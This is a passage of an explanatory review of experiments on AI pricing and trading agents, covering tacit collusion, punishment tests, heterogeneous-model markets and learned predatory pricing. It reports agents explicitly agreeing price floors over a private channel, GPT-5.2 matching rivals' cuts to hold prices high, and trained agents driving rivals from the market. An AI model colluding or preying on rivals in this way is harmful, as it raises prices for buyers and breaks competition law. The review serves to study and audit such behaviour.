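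One of Jain and Kiran's prompts told the agents to dominate the market and use aggressive tactics, and the other asked for efficient decisions and "operational efficiency". With the efficiency prompt, each firm had taken over one product after two rounds, whereas with the aggressive prompt they had only partly specialised after five. Each set-up ran for just ten rounds, so the results illustrate the effect more than they measure it. The firms may also have specialised for innocent reasons, for instance because each could make one product more cheaply, and the article doesn't give the costs or prices needed to check. Still, in both this experiment and the GPT-4 one, the agents competed less when the prompt didn't mention beating a rival, and most firms would write a businesslike prompt that asks for profit or efficiency. The section on market rules covers prompts designed to prevent collusion.

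### Plans to avoid a price war

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the plans that the GPT-4 agents wrote for themselves. Of the 88,419 sentences in these plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt. A typical plan was to avoid drastic price drops because a price war could erode profits.

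To test whether the sentences in an agent's plans affect its prices, the researchers went back to an early round of a finished market, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original rounds, an increase of about 4% of the monopoly markup of 0.92. Inserting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered prices by 0.038. The deletion was the same in both tests, so it cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

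So the plans do influence the price, but only a little, and the trials covered only rounds 2 to 13, before prices had settled. An agent that writes about price wars may be wrong to expect its rival to retaliate, but its caution keeps its own price up either way.

Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. With the profit prompt, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price in the next round was about 0.01 lower. With the undercutting prompt, the difference was about a fifth as large. They read this as consistent with rewards and punishments. But a seller who never thinks about the future also lowers its price when its rival does, because the most profitable price against a cheaper rival is lower. Researchers cannot distinguish this from punishment using ordinary prices alone, so they have to force a price cut and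 observe how the agent responds.

### Price floors and matching to the penny

Agents that can talk to each other don't need to guess how a rival will react. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each maximised its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In round 1, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. This is a cartel by the definitions used here. A later section describes similar cartels that agents formed by email in a simulated vending business.

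Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices are weaker evidence of it than an agreed price floor. Competing sellers of identical goods also end up charging equal prices, though lower ones, and Anthropic's account doesn't include price levels for these games. The board does let sellers see a price cut and respond quickly. If rivals match every cut in the next round, undercutting wins extra customers for only one round.

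Anthropic's own explanation emphasizes the agents' similarity more than their strategy. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so the variety that normally drives competition disappears. This similarity can also hurt the agents. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which ruined their scores. Similarity is therefore a better explanation for equal prices than for prices that stay high.

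### Forcing a seller to undercut

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test directly whether anything enforces the high prices. They copy a running market, including the agents' notes and all future random draws, make one agent in the copy cut its price by 10% for a single round, and then let both versions continue. If both sellers charge 1.81, for example, one is made to charge 1.63. If the other seller then charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, which counts as a response of 1. A seller that only maximises its current profit would have a response of 0.29 to 0.44, depending on the prices. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is clearly larger than that and the cut is unprofitable.

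Q-learning agents in the pricing game pass this test with a response of 1.3. They also cut their prices by about as much when a rival *raises* its price, as in the audit described in the previous section. The test therefore detects whether a reaction makes undercutting costly, regardless of the rule behind it.

Tran and Yu tested six openly available language models with their own prompt and found no sign that any of them punished a rival for undercutting. Only Qwen3-32B responded to undercutting more strongly than a short-sighted seller would, and it responded almost as strongly when told to care only about current profit. Many of the models' prices were high, but for a reason unrelated to the rival. Multiplying all costs, values and prices by ten only changes the currency, so a seller who understood the market would charge ten times as much. The model Phi-4 priced 85% of the way from the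 competitive to the monopoly level in the original currency, but slightly below the competitive level in the new one. It apparently chose numbers that looked like reasonable prices.

They also repeated the set-up of Fish and colleagues with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Its prices stayed near the competitive level. When told to maximise only the current round's profit, the agent still showed the statistical pattern that Fish and colleagues had linked to punishment, and the pattern was twice as strong as in GPT-4. An agent that maximises only current profit has no reason to punish, so the pattern cannot be evidence of punishment.

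GPT-5.2 was the exception, matching a 10% price cut in full. Its response was 1.01, where a short-sighted seller's would have been 0.37. Its notes contained the rule, in one case worded as "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". Tran and Yu then rebuilt one of the high-priced markets, kept all the notes, and changed only the goal, telling the agent to care about current profit alone. Its response fell to 0.40, about what a short-sighted seller would do. The agent still had the rule in its notes but followed it only when future profit counted. This is the best evidence so far that a language model without special training can sustain tacit collusion in the strict sense.

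It didn't do so reliably. Two of the eight markets, which each ran for 100 rounds, settled at prices close to a cartel's. Another settled so far above the monopoly price that the sellers earned only 61% of the competitive profit. In a fourth, the two sellers' prices were far apart. Prices ended low in two others and were still falling in the last two. The average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, but with only eight markets the difference could be chance. Such variation between markets would also explain why average price and average profit didn't match in the GPT-5.2 markets of Fish and colleagues. Tran and Yu did not test other companies' leading models in this way, and they chose the two high-priced markets for closer study after seeing the results.

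Some of the open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their replies but never retaliated, so an agent's replies alone are not enough to show whether it colludes.

### What agents learn from their training rivals

A firm could also train a language model on the pricing game itself. Tran and Yu did this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model that initially charged far more than a monopolist would and earned 13% of the competitive profit. They used GRPO, a common trial-and-error method for training language models. The model plays a group of sessions from the same starting point, and GRPO scores each price and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. The forward-looking version includes profits from later rounds in the score, with each round counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. The myopic version counts only the current round's profit,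 so an agent cannot learn that a price cut will have later consequences.

The most natural training partner for an agent is a copy of itself, an arrangement known as self-play. After self-play, the forward-looking agent charged its cost plus 0.50 in all but two of 8,000 prices, close to the competitive markup of 0.47. It did not respond to its rival's prices, even to a 10% cut. The myopic agent ended up with nearly the same markup, so looking ahead made almost no difference. The forward-looking agent had learned a fixed markup, because when Tran and Yu multiplied the currency by ten, it still added 0.50 to its cost. The competitive markup was now 4.73, and the agent's profit fell to 11% of the competitive level. Tran and Yu argue that a copy never undercuts systematically, so nothing in training connects a good price with what the rival has just done.

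They then trained new agents against two scripted rivals. One plays tit-for-tat, charging whatever the agent charged in the previous round. The other, a cheater, starts from the monopoly price but undercuts it by 10 to 25% in about half of all rounds. If the agent responds with a price war, setting a price well below both the competitive level and the cheater's own price, the cheater stops undercutting for ten rounds. After training, each agent played against a copy of itself. The table shows the first forward-looking run of each kind, with gains and losses as a share of one round's competitive profit.

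| Training partner | Price | Profit, relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | The cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0 | loses 0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 | gains 0.39 |
| The cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | loses 0.18 |

The agents trained against tit-for-tat and against the cheater charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, so an observer couldn't tell from the market alone that they have learned different strategies. The agent trained against tit-for-tat has learned only not to undercut. It keeps its price high even when a rival cuts theirs, so a newcomer could undercut it and keep the gain. The agent trained against the cheater has learned to copy its rival's last price, which makes a 10% cut unprofitable. In the self-play row, a price cut loses money because the price is already near the competitive level, not because the rival punishes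 the cut.

The enforcement is also fragile. Only four of nine runs against the cheater produced pairs that made a 10% price cut unprofitable, and two of those did so narrowly. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other until prices fell to cost or below. Myopic agents did not learn to enforce high prices, and priced near the competitive level after training against either rival.

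None of the agents discovered the price war, although it would have earned about 5% more than matching the cheater. In each run, the agent answered the cheater roughly 40,000 times but chose a price low enough for a war only 5 to 23 times, too rarely to learn the strategy from training. Tabular Q-learning agents, which try every price at random, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but with thirty times as much experience. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the language model's answers with a price war, it learned to wage one. In three of four runs, though, it did so only in situations like those where they had forced it.

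These models are small, with up to 4 billion parameters, and were trained only briefly, so a large model might well learn more. However, untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters were no quicker to try the price war. The results are also a reason to ask what a pricing agent trained against, because its current prices may not show how it will respond to a competitor who undercuts it.

### The same test in a trading game

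Tran and Yu also ran their tests in a model of a financial market that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Two informed traders know an asset's true value and submit orders, while noise traders submit random ones. A market maker, who has to take the other side of every trade, sees only the total and raises the price as net buying grows. Each informed trader earns the gap between value and price on every unit, so a bigger order earns that gap on more units but also pushes the price towards the true value, which reduces the profit per unit for both.

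The traders collude by ordering less. In the basic version of the model, each competitive trader orders 0.71 units for every unit of value, while each cartel member orders 0.53 and earns an eighth more. Colluding traders punish a rival for trading more aggressively by doing the same. The extra profit from collusion must come from someone else in the market. In Tran and Yu's main runs, the market maker follows a fixed pricing rule and would bear the loss, while in other versions of the model the noise traders would.

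Q-learning traders limited their orders almost as much as a cartel would, closing 86% of the gap between competition and a cartel. But the others did not punish a trader who stopped holding back, and that trader gained 23% of a round's competitive profit. Traders trained to care only about the current round held back even more, although they had no reason to protect future profits. They did so because of a learning error. Random trades by others sometimes make a large order lose money, and the agent then abandons large orders too soon. When Tran and Yu let the agents update their estimates for orders they had not placed, the effect disappeared. John Asker and colleagues had applied the same remedy to pricing agents.

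Language models trained by self-play learned a simpler habit of ordering one unit per unit of the asset's value. In a market with twice the noise, where a cartel's members would order 1.06, this looks like nearly perfect collusion and earns as much. In the basic market, where competitive traders would order 0.71, the same habit looks like reckless competition. A lone trader also ordered this way, as did one trained to ignore the future.

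Models with no special training didn't punish either. Of 140 tests, two showed a significant response, and chance would produce about three. GPT-5.5 played the competitive equilibrium. A message channel didn't help traders collude, unlike in Anthropic's pricing game. The small model Qwen3-8B proposed acting together in about 80% of its relevant messages, but it never threatened its partner or reacted when the partner traded more. The two experiments used different models and different markets, so it's unclear which of these explains the different results.

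### One model, two ways of asking

Even when the model stays the same, the outcome depends on what a firm lets its agent see. Bichler and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a market with identical goods, a unit cost of 0.10 and buyers willing to pay up to 0.36. In one arrangement, close to that of Fish and colleagues, the model set a price each round after reading the raw record, including the rival's prices. Two such agents kept prices high, and buyers got only 15% of the available gains from trade. In the other, the model saw a summary of its own results without the rival's prices, and set probabilities for its prices over the next 25 rounds. Prices fell close to cost, and buyers got 95% of the gains.

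These arrangements differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the market with differentiated goods. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the record each roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. Each change was tested in only five runs, and the results varied widely between runs. With the raw record and visible prices, 96 to 99% of the agents' notes discussed the rival, compared with 3 to 6% with summaries and hidden prices. An agent that isn't thinking about its rival looks for the price that sells best.

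Hiding prices doesn't always help buyers. In one run, an agent with the full record faced an agent that saw only a summary of its own results. The fully informed agent kept returning to a high price, and the other found from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. The price paid averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, more than twice the cost. When both could see each other's prices, the fully informed agent stayed at the ceiling of 0.36 and never retaliated, while its rival undercut it by one small step in a third of the rounds and took 66% of the profit. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest" and don't claim it is an equilibrium.

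A learning rule called coin betting, which uses the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned, exploited such an agent more thoroughly. In a 300-round run, it stayed one or two steps below the language model's high price and collected 71% of the profit. The language model kept its price high for about 200 rounds before lowering it, and both prices then fell to about 0.19. A delay like that would give a newcomer a long time to sell to nearly all of an incumbent's customers at a good margin.

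## Markets where rival sellers run different models

In most experiments so far, every seller ran the same agent. Real competitors buy software from different vendors, feed it different data and differ in how soon they need a profit. Keppo and colleagues paired language-model agents that differed in one respect at a time, and most of these pairs charged less than two identical patient agents. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put models from four companies into one market. Some mixtures kept prices higher than markets where every seller ran the same model, and the model that held the price up tended to earn less than the ones that followed it.

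### Why one weak partner can be enough

Keppo and colleagues begin with a theory of two sellers who can charge either the competitive price or one agreed high price. Let *C* be a seller's profit per round when both charge the high price, *N* its profit when both charge the competitive price, and *D* its profit when it cuts its price and the rival does not. Under the grim trigger from the first section, the high price lasts only if each seller's discount factor is at least

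(*D* − *C*) ÷ (*D* − *N*)

The first prediction is that one impatient seller brings the high price down, however patient the other is. In the two-price market from the section on Q-learning, *D* is 0.3679, *C* is 0.3375 and *N* is 0.2229, so the threshold is 0.21. A discount factor of 0.95 is well above that, while a discount factor of 0 is below it. The threshold rises with the agreed price, so a fairly impatient seller might still stick to a lower price.

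The second prediction concerns information. If the rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ in each round, the threshold becomes

(*D* − *C*) ÷ [*D* − *C* + ρ(*C* − *N*)]

With the same profits, the minimum discount factor at which a seller will keep colluding is 0.35 when its rival notices half of all price cuts and 0.73 when the rival notices a tenth. A seller with a badly informed rival has more reason to undercut, because the rival is less likely to notice and retaliate. But two sellers with discount factors of 0.95 could collude even if each noticed only 1.4% of cuts, so in theory collusion between patient sellers collapses only when one of them misses nearly every cut.

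### Pairs that differ in one respect

Keppo and colleagues tested both predictions in the two-seller logit market from the earlier sections, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The researchers told each agent its discount factor, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one, but not the demand formula. They ran each pairing ten times, ending a run when the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

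The index in this table follows from the demand formula if both sellers charge the average price.

| Pair | Average price | Rise above competitive price | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| Both patient, one a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
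| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |

A single short-sighted agent halved the price rise, whereas the theory predicted that the rise would disappear. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. By the demand formula, the patient agent earned 0.264 a round and the short-sighted one 0.298, both more than the 0.223 each would have earned under competition. The mixed pair's price was close to midway between the prices charged by two patient agents and by two short-sighted ones. Replacing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowers prices, but these figures give no sign that the difference between the agents has an additional effect.

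The information test has a similar gap, with no pair in which neither agent saw the other's prices. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding prices from both sellers roughly halved the excess, so the lack of price data may matter more than the difference in what the two agents can see. In the run described, the less informed agent kept its price at 1.60. Its rival tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55, where it earned 0.277 while the other earned 0.248.

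Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent appeared to weaken collusion the most. The two never settled within 1,000 rounds, and prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner's table was frozen and 8% above when it kept learning. Both figures use the lower of the two prices in the final round, so they understate the average. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm, but this experiment is weak support for that because the Q-learners had trained with another Q-learner. The earlier audit showed that such agents lose most of their high prices even when paired with an unfamiliar Q-learner.

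A difference in model size hardly lowered the price, though the agents took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. Both models were versions of DeepSeek-R1, so this is weak evidence about models from rival companies. Keppo and colleagues call the larger model the leader, but in their example it charged less, about 1.75 against the smaller model's 1.80. The larger model earned 0.343 a round, slightly more than a member of a perfect cartel would, and the smaller model earned 0.300.

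Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of identical patient sellers. The price averaged 2.00 with three sellers and 1.63 with four. With five, prices failed to settle, and the lowest ended at about 1.51. The paper reports these as rises of 36%, 11% and 3%, all measured against the competitive price for two sellers. By the demand formula, the competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, so the correct rises are 46%, 23% and 15%. The price with three sellers was exactly the monopoly price for three. Collusion did weaken with four and five sellers, but considerably less than the published percentages suggest.

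In a shorter check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per pairing, prices were again lower when the agents differed. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. So many buyers leave at that price that the index would be only 0.14. With one patient and one short-sighted agent, the average price was 2.00 and the index was about 0.96, so both buyers and sellers were better off.

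### Four companies' models in one market

Lee used the same demand formula with four sellers, which gives a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The agents were the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each agent received a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt, a table of the last 20 rounds and its own brief notes. Lee tested eleven combinations: four in which all the sellers used the same model, six with two sellers from each of two models, and one with one seller from each of the four models. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the results come from the last 50 rounds.

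In uniform markets, the profit-gain index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's index was negative because its prices, which averaged 2.62 and never settled, were high enough to drive buyers away, not because competition was fierce. The next table gives the index for the mixed markets and for each model within them. The second column gives the average index of the same models in their uniform markets.

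| Models in the market | Average when uniform | Mixed | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Gemini, DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | – | 0.87 | – |
| Claude, DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | – | 0.27 | 0.39 | – |
| Gemini, GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.52 | – | – | 0.17 |
| Claude, GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | – | 0.25 | – | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek, GPT | 0.04 | −0.11 | – | – | 0.26 | −0.48 |
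| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.29 |

Lee traces the pattern to the first 30 rounds. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell quickly, and after about round 30 both models nearly stopped changing them. Gemini's prices started and settled highest, so its partners often settled at a high price too. Claude started lower, and DeepSeek, which answered most early undercuts with a cut of its own, pulled Claude's price down further before it settled.

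Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. Lee attributes the near-competitive profits in the market with all four models to the lack of a model that could anchor the price. But Lee did not test the other three models together without GPT, so GPT's unstable pricing, rather than the variety of models, may explain the low profits. In the markets without GPT, mixed ones averaged 0.66 and uniform ones 0.58.

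The effects of individual mixtures are uncertain. After correction for testing seven mixtures, only the drop in the four-model market is statistically significant, and only on one of two tests. The evidence is stronger for the profit differences within the two-model markets, where DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. In the four-model market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

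### How the leader pays for the follower

An example with invented numbers shows where the follower's profit comes from. Shops A and B sell similar goods that cost them 10 each.

| | A charges | B charges | A sells | B sells | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold the high price | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| B goes just below | 20 | 19 | 37 | 64 | 370 | 576 |
| A matches | 19 | 19 | 51 | 51 | 459 | 459 |
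| Full competition | 14 | 14 | 56 | 56 | 224 | 224 |

When B drops its price to 19, 13 customers switch from A and one new buyer appears. A had made a profit of 10 on each of the 13, so it loses 130. B makes 9 on each of its 14 extra sales, or 126 in total, of which 117 comes from A's former customers. It also charges its 50 existing customers 1 less each, which reduces its overall gain to 76.

If A matches the cut in the following round, B has gained 76 once and then earns 41 less than before in every round that both stay at 19, so two such rounds wipe out the gain. If A stays at 20, B gains the 76 every round. A would do better in the next round by matching, but if it expects that to set off a price war, 370 seems better than 224. An agent that is mainly concerned with avoiding price wars can therefore accept the lower profit for a long time.

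In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. That six-cent difference left Gemini with an index of 0.59 and DeepSeek with 0.87. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price in only 22% of cases when a rival had newly undercut it, and Claude in 18%. Lee counts any undercut of a cent or more, so some of these were hardly worth answering, though larger ones would be. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price and one drops to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while the profits of the other three fall to 0.08, about what they would earn under full competition. A follower therefore benefits from keeping its price close to the leader's, because a leader earning only competitive profits has no reason to hold its price.

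Gemini earned less than it would have from an equal split, but still far more than it would have under competition. Next to Claude, it also earned more than in a market where every seller ran Gemini. DeepSeek's gain was much larger, from 0.24 among copies of itself to 0.87 with Gemini.

### Lower prices or a different split

Differences between agents break up high prices when one agent keeps changing its price, as with GPT and the Q-learners. A short-sighted or poorly informed agent does stop changing its price, but at a lower level. If each agent stops while its price is still high, a gap of a few cents mainly determines which firm gets the money and makes little difference to buyers. Lee measured buyers' gains on a scale from 0 under a cartel to 1 under competition. The score was −0.01 with Gemini and Claude and 0.32 with Gemini and DeepSeek, but 0.94 with all four models.

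Lee's evidence applies more directly to firms that buy from different vendors, because Keppo and colleagues mostly varied the settings of one model. It also has some support from *Institutional AI* (2026), which, according to Lee, found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model in a market where firms choose quantities. The ranking of particular models is much less likely to last, because Lee used one prompt and the cheapest versions, and a new release could change which model leads.

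Even in a fixed pair of agents, the one that earns more may change with the setup. Bichler and colleagues paired two Gemini agents, one with the full price record and one with a summary. When both saw each other's prices, the agent with the summary took 86% of the profit late in the run. When the researchers hid the rival's price from that agent, the agent with the full record took 75%. When both agents ran GPT-5.6 Terra with moderate reasoning and saw each other's prices, the agent with the full record took 96%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results show that the advantage can reverse, but not how often. A later section covers mixed models running shops over a simulated year.

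### When many firms rent the same model

Firms can end up with identical agents without planning to. Fish and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT Store already offers several ready-made pricing assistants, so competitors could use the same instructions as well as the same model.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often copies of one model make the same choice without communicating. They asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter or a city. When the researchers rewarded matching answers, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and two people 31%. When they rewarded different answers, the copies still agreed 27% of the time and people 4%. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

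Sellers do not always gain by charging the same price. In four of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers all stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. Four copies of DeepSeek often undercut each other until prices fell to about the competitive level. The effect of a shared model on prices depends on the model, and if the provider changes it, the pricing of every firm that rents it could change too.

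*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) describes how a shared model could drift towards high prices through retraining. In one version of its market, two sellers earn 3 each if both price high and 2 each if both price low. If their prices differ, the high-priced seller earns 1.5 and the other 3.5. A seller choosing independently always earns more with the low price. Suppose both sellers ask the same model and get the same advice with probability *m*. High-price advice then earns 3*m* + 1.5(1 − *m*) on average, and low-price advice earns 2*m* + 3.5(1 − *m*), so high-price advice earns more once *m* exceeds two thirds. A provider that retrained the model on both sellers' results would then teach it to recommend high prices, although neither seller had tried to collude.

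In Cao and Hu's fuller theory, low prices are the only lasting outcome when the model's answers are random enough. When the answers are more consistent, either high or low prices can last, and the model's initial leaning helps determine which do. Firms usually want consistent answers, but this sensible precaution could allow high prices to last. The theory's weak point is its assumption that a provider retrains its model on competing sellers' profits. Cao and Hu cite providers' policies on collecting user data, but those policies don't show that providers do this.

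*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, an experiment with human participants, suggests why firms might choose the same tool anyway. Two firms that both used the same algorithm to set prices held the monopoly price and earned 120 a round each. When only one used it, that firm earned 57 and its rival 95, another case of a seller's high price benefiting its cheaper rival. Two firms without the algorithm earned 50 each. Adopting it therefore raised a firm's average earnings whatever the other firm did, but a lone adopter got little of the benefit. In the first game, 59% of those who adopted it and faced a human rival earned less than the average for two humans. Many pairs failed to adopt it together, and after some practice, prices were higher in the markets where people had no algorithm to choose.

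## Learned predatory pricing in a market that firms can leave

In the experiments described so far, sellers never had to close. In *Algorithmic Predation*, Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025) trained pricing agents in a market where firms can fail. When one agent's firm had much lower costs than its two rivals, the agent learned to keep its price very low until at least one of them had left, and then to raise it. Economists have argued since the 1950s over whether a rational firm would ever do this.

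### Why buying a rival looks cheaper

The doubts began with Standard Oil, the American refining company that lost an antitrust case in 1911. It had a reputation for ruining competitors with local price cuts. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, went through the trial record and found little sign of this. Standard had mostly bought its competitors, including 123 refineries, and McGee argued that buying them made more sense than fighting them.

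An attacker loses more money in a price war than its victims do. To force the price down, it has to serve the customers it draws away. If every firm has the same unit cost, a firm with three quarters of the market sells three times as much as all its rivals together and loses about three times as much money. The rivals can also close for a while, leave all the loss-making sales to the attacker, and reopen when the price goes up. Even if they go bankrupt, someone else can buy their plants and restart them.

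In the first section's example, A sacrificed 175 over five rounds to drive B out, and then earned 100 a round alone. Together they had been earning 50 a round. A could instead have paid B 30 a round to close, more than B's earnings of 25, and kept 70 a round from the start. As McGee acknowledged, this works only if the law allows it. New entrants can also make the buyout fail, but they can make predation fail in the same way.

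Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, credit McGee's article with "an astonishing influence" on American antitrust policy. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, in *Predatory Pricing*, attribute the courts' belief that predation is very rare largely to that article and a later study by Roland Koller. Koller judged that firms had attempted predation in 7 of 23 well-documented court cases and succeeded in four of those. Zerbe and Cooper later found predation in 27 of 40. Both counts probably miss many cases, because the strongest complaints tend to be settled. Some of the episodes that Bolton and colleagues collect are hard to explain except as predation. For example, a group of shipping lines in the China trade sent empty ships to Hankow to underbid a newcomer.

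Bolton and colleagues also object that McGee's argument depends on everyone being well informed. A bank that sees a borrower losing money may not be able to tell predation from bad management, so it may stop lending to a sound firm. A newcomer may take an incumbent's low price as a sign of low costs and leave a market where it could have survived.

In his 1966 work on what economists call the long-purse argument, Lester Telser reasoned that a rational predator won't start a price war against a firm with enough reserves to survive it, according to the summary in *Excess Liquidity against Predation* (Zusai, 2009). Telser didn't ask whether a newcomer can raise that much money. Lerner (1995), in *Pricing and Financial Resources*, found signs in the prices of 733 disk drives from the 1980s that some could not. In years when small manufacturers could raise little new capital, drives that competed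 closely with theirs sold for less than other drives.

### Paying the first customer

Predation can be rational even without hidden information or a shortage of cash. In *The Economics of Predation*, Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014) studied two initially identical firms whose production costs fall with every unit they sell. In their main example, a firm's first unit costs 10, its second 7.50 and its fourth 5.63. One buyer arrives in each period. Either firm may then close, and a new firm may replace one that has left.

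This market has several equilibria. In one, both firms offer to pay the first buyer 34.78 to take a unit. The winner, whose cost drops to 7.50, charges the next buyer 0.08, which leaves its rival little chance of a sale. While the rival sells nothing, it has a 22% chance of closing in each period, and it has most likely closed by the fourth. The winner then charges 8.62. No new firm enters, since it would start with a cost of 10 against an experienced incumbent. In another equilibrium, prices stay between about 5 and 7 and both firms survive. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the firms expect, because firms that believe predation will work price low enough to make it work.

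McGee's point about equal costs isn't decisive, because these firms have equal costs until one wins the first sale. But the example makes predation harder to define. A firm that sells cheaply to gain experience would do so even if its rival could never leave. Besanko and colleagues therefore split the reward for a low price into parts. An extra sale lowers the firm's own future costs, denies the same experience to the rival, and makes the rival more likely to close.

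Under the narrowest of Besanko and colleagues' three definitions, only a price's effect on the rival's exit counts as predatory. They recomputed the market's equilibria with firms that ignored this effect when setting prices. In the main example, the equilibrium with the price war remained. It disappeared only when firms ignored everything they gained from holding the rival back. It is therefore hard to distinguish low prices that keep a rival weak from low prices that drive it out, even with complete information about the market.

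### Selten's market with exit

Pieroth and colleagues built on a 1965 model by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which buyers move only gradually to cheaper sellers, perhaps out of habit or because switching takes effort. In each round, a firm earns

profit = (*p* − *c*) × (*D* − *p*)

Here *p* is its price, *c* its unit cost and *D* its demand, which in this model means the price at which it would sell nothing. The number of units it sells is *D* − *p*. Its demand in the next round is

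next *D* = *D* + average price of all firms − *p*

A firm gains demand when it charges less than the average price and loses demand when it charges more. In Selten's model, firms never leave the market. Pieroth and colleagues added a rule that a firm leaves permanently once its demand falls below its unit cost, because no buyer would then pay what a unit costs to make. The remaining firms take over its customers.

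Suppose A has a unit cost of 0.51, B and C have unit costs of 0.80, and all three start with a demand of 1. If A cared only about the first round, it would charge 0.755, halfway between its cost and its demand, and earn 0.060. At a price of 0.55, it earns just 0.018. But if B and C charge 0.85, the average price is 0.75, so A's demand rises to 1.20 and theirs falls to 0.90. One more round like this is enough to remove them both:

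| Round | A's demand | A's price | A's profit | B's and C's demand | B's and C's price | B's and C's profit (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.018 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.020 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.16 | 0.417 | – | – | – |

After the second round, B and C have a demand of 0.797, just below their cost, and leave the market. A takes over their customers and can charge more than twice its earlier price without losing demand, because a lone seller's price is always the average price.

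B and C could defend themselves better by charging less than 0.85, but the rules don't let any firm price below its own cost. If all three firms price at cost, B and C still lose 0.097 of demand per round, which puts them below 0.80 after three rounds. In a game of four rounds, A can win this way whenever its cost is below 0.60.

Only one rival may also leave, because its departure can raise the other's demand enough to keep it in the market. Suppose A has a demand of 1.39, B 0.82 and C 0.79. If C leaves, B's demand rises to 0.95 under the formula for dividing C's customers. B and C therefore each have a reason to outlast the other, even though they are identical.

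### Four outcomes from 1,200 training runs

The experiment had three firms and four rounds. B and C always had a cost of 0.80, while A's cost varied across 60 values from 0.42 to 0.95. Pieroth and colleagues gave each firm its own neural network, which turned the state of the market into a probability for each possible price. They trained all three networks together with either PPO, one of the methods in the earlier neural-network experiment, or REINFORCE, a related method that is older and simpler. Both methods make a price more likely if it led to a high total profit over the four rounds. With two information settings and five repetitions of each combination, there were 1,200 training runs. Each run consisted of 20 million simulated games and took no more than about ten minutes.

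What the agents learned depended on A's cost:

- With the lowest costs, A drove out both rivals. Pieroth and colleagues call this dominance.
- With a smaller advantage, A drove out one rival and shared the market with the other, which they call predation.
- When the costs were closer together, all three firms stayed in competition.
- When A's cost was far above 0.80, B and C drove A out, which they call marginalisation.

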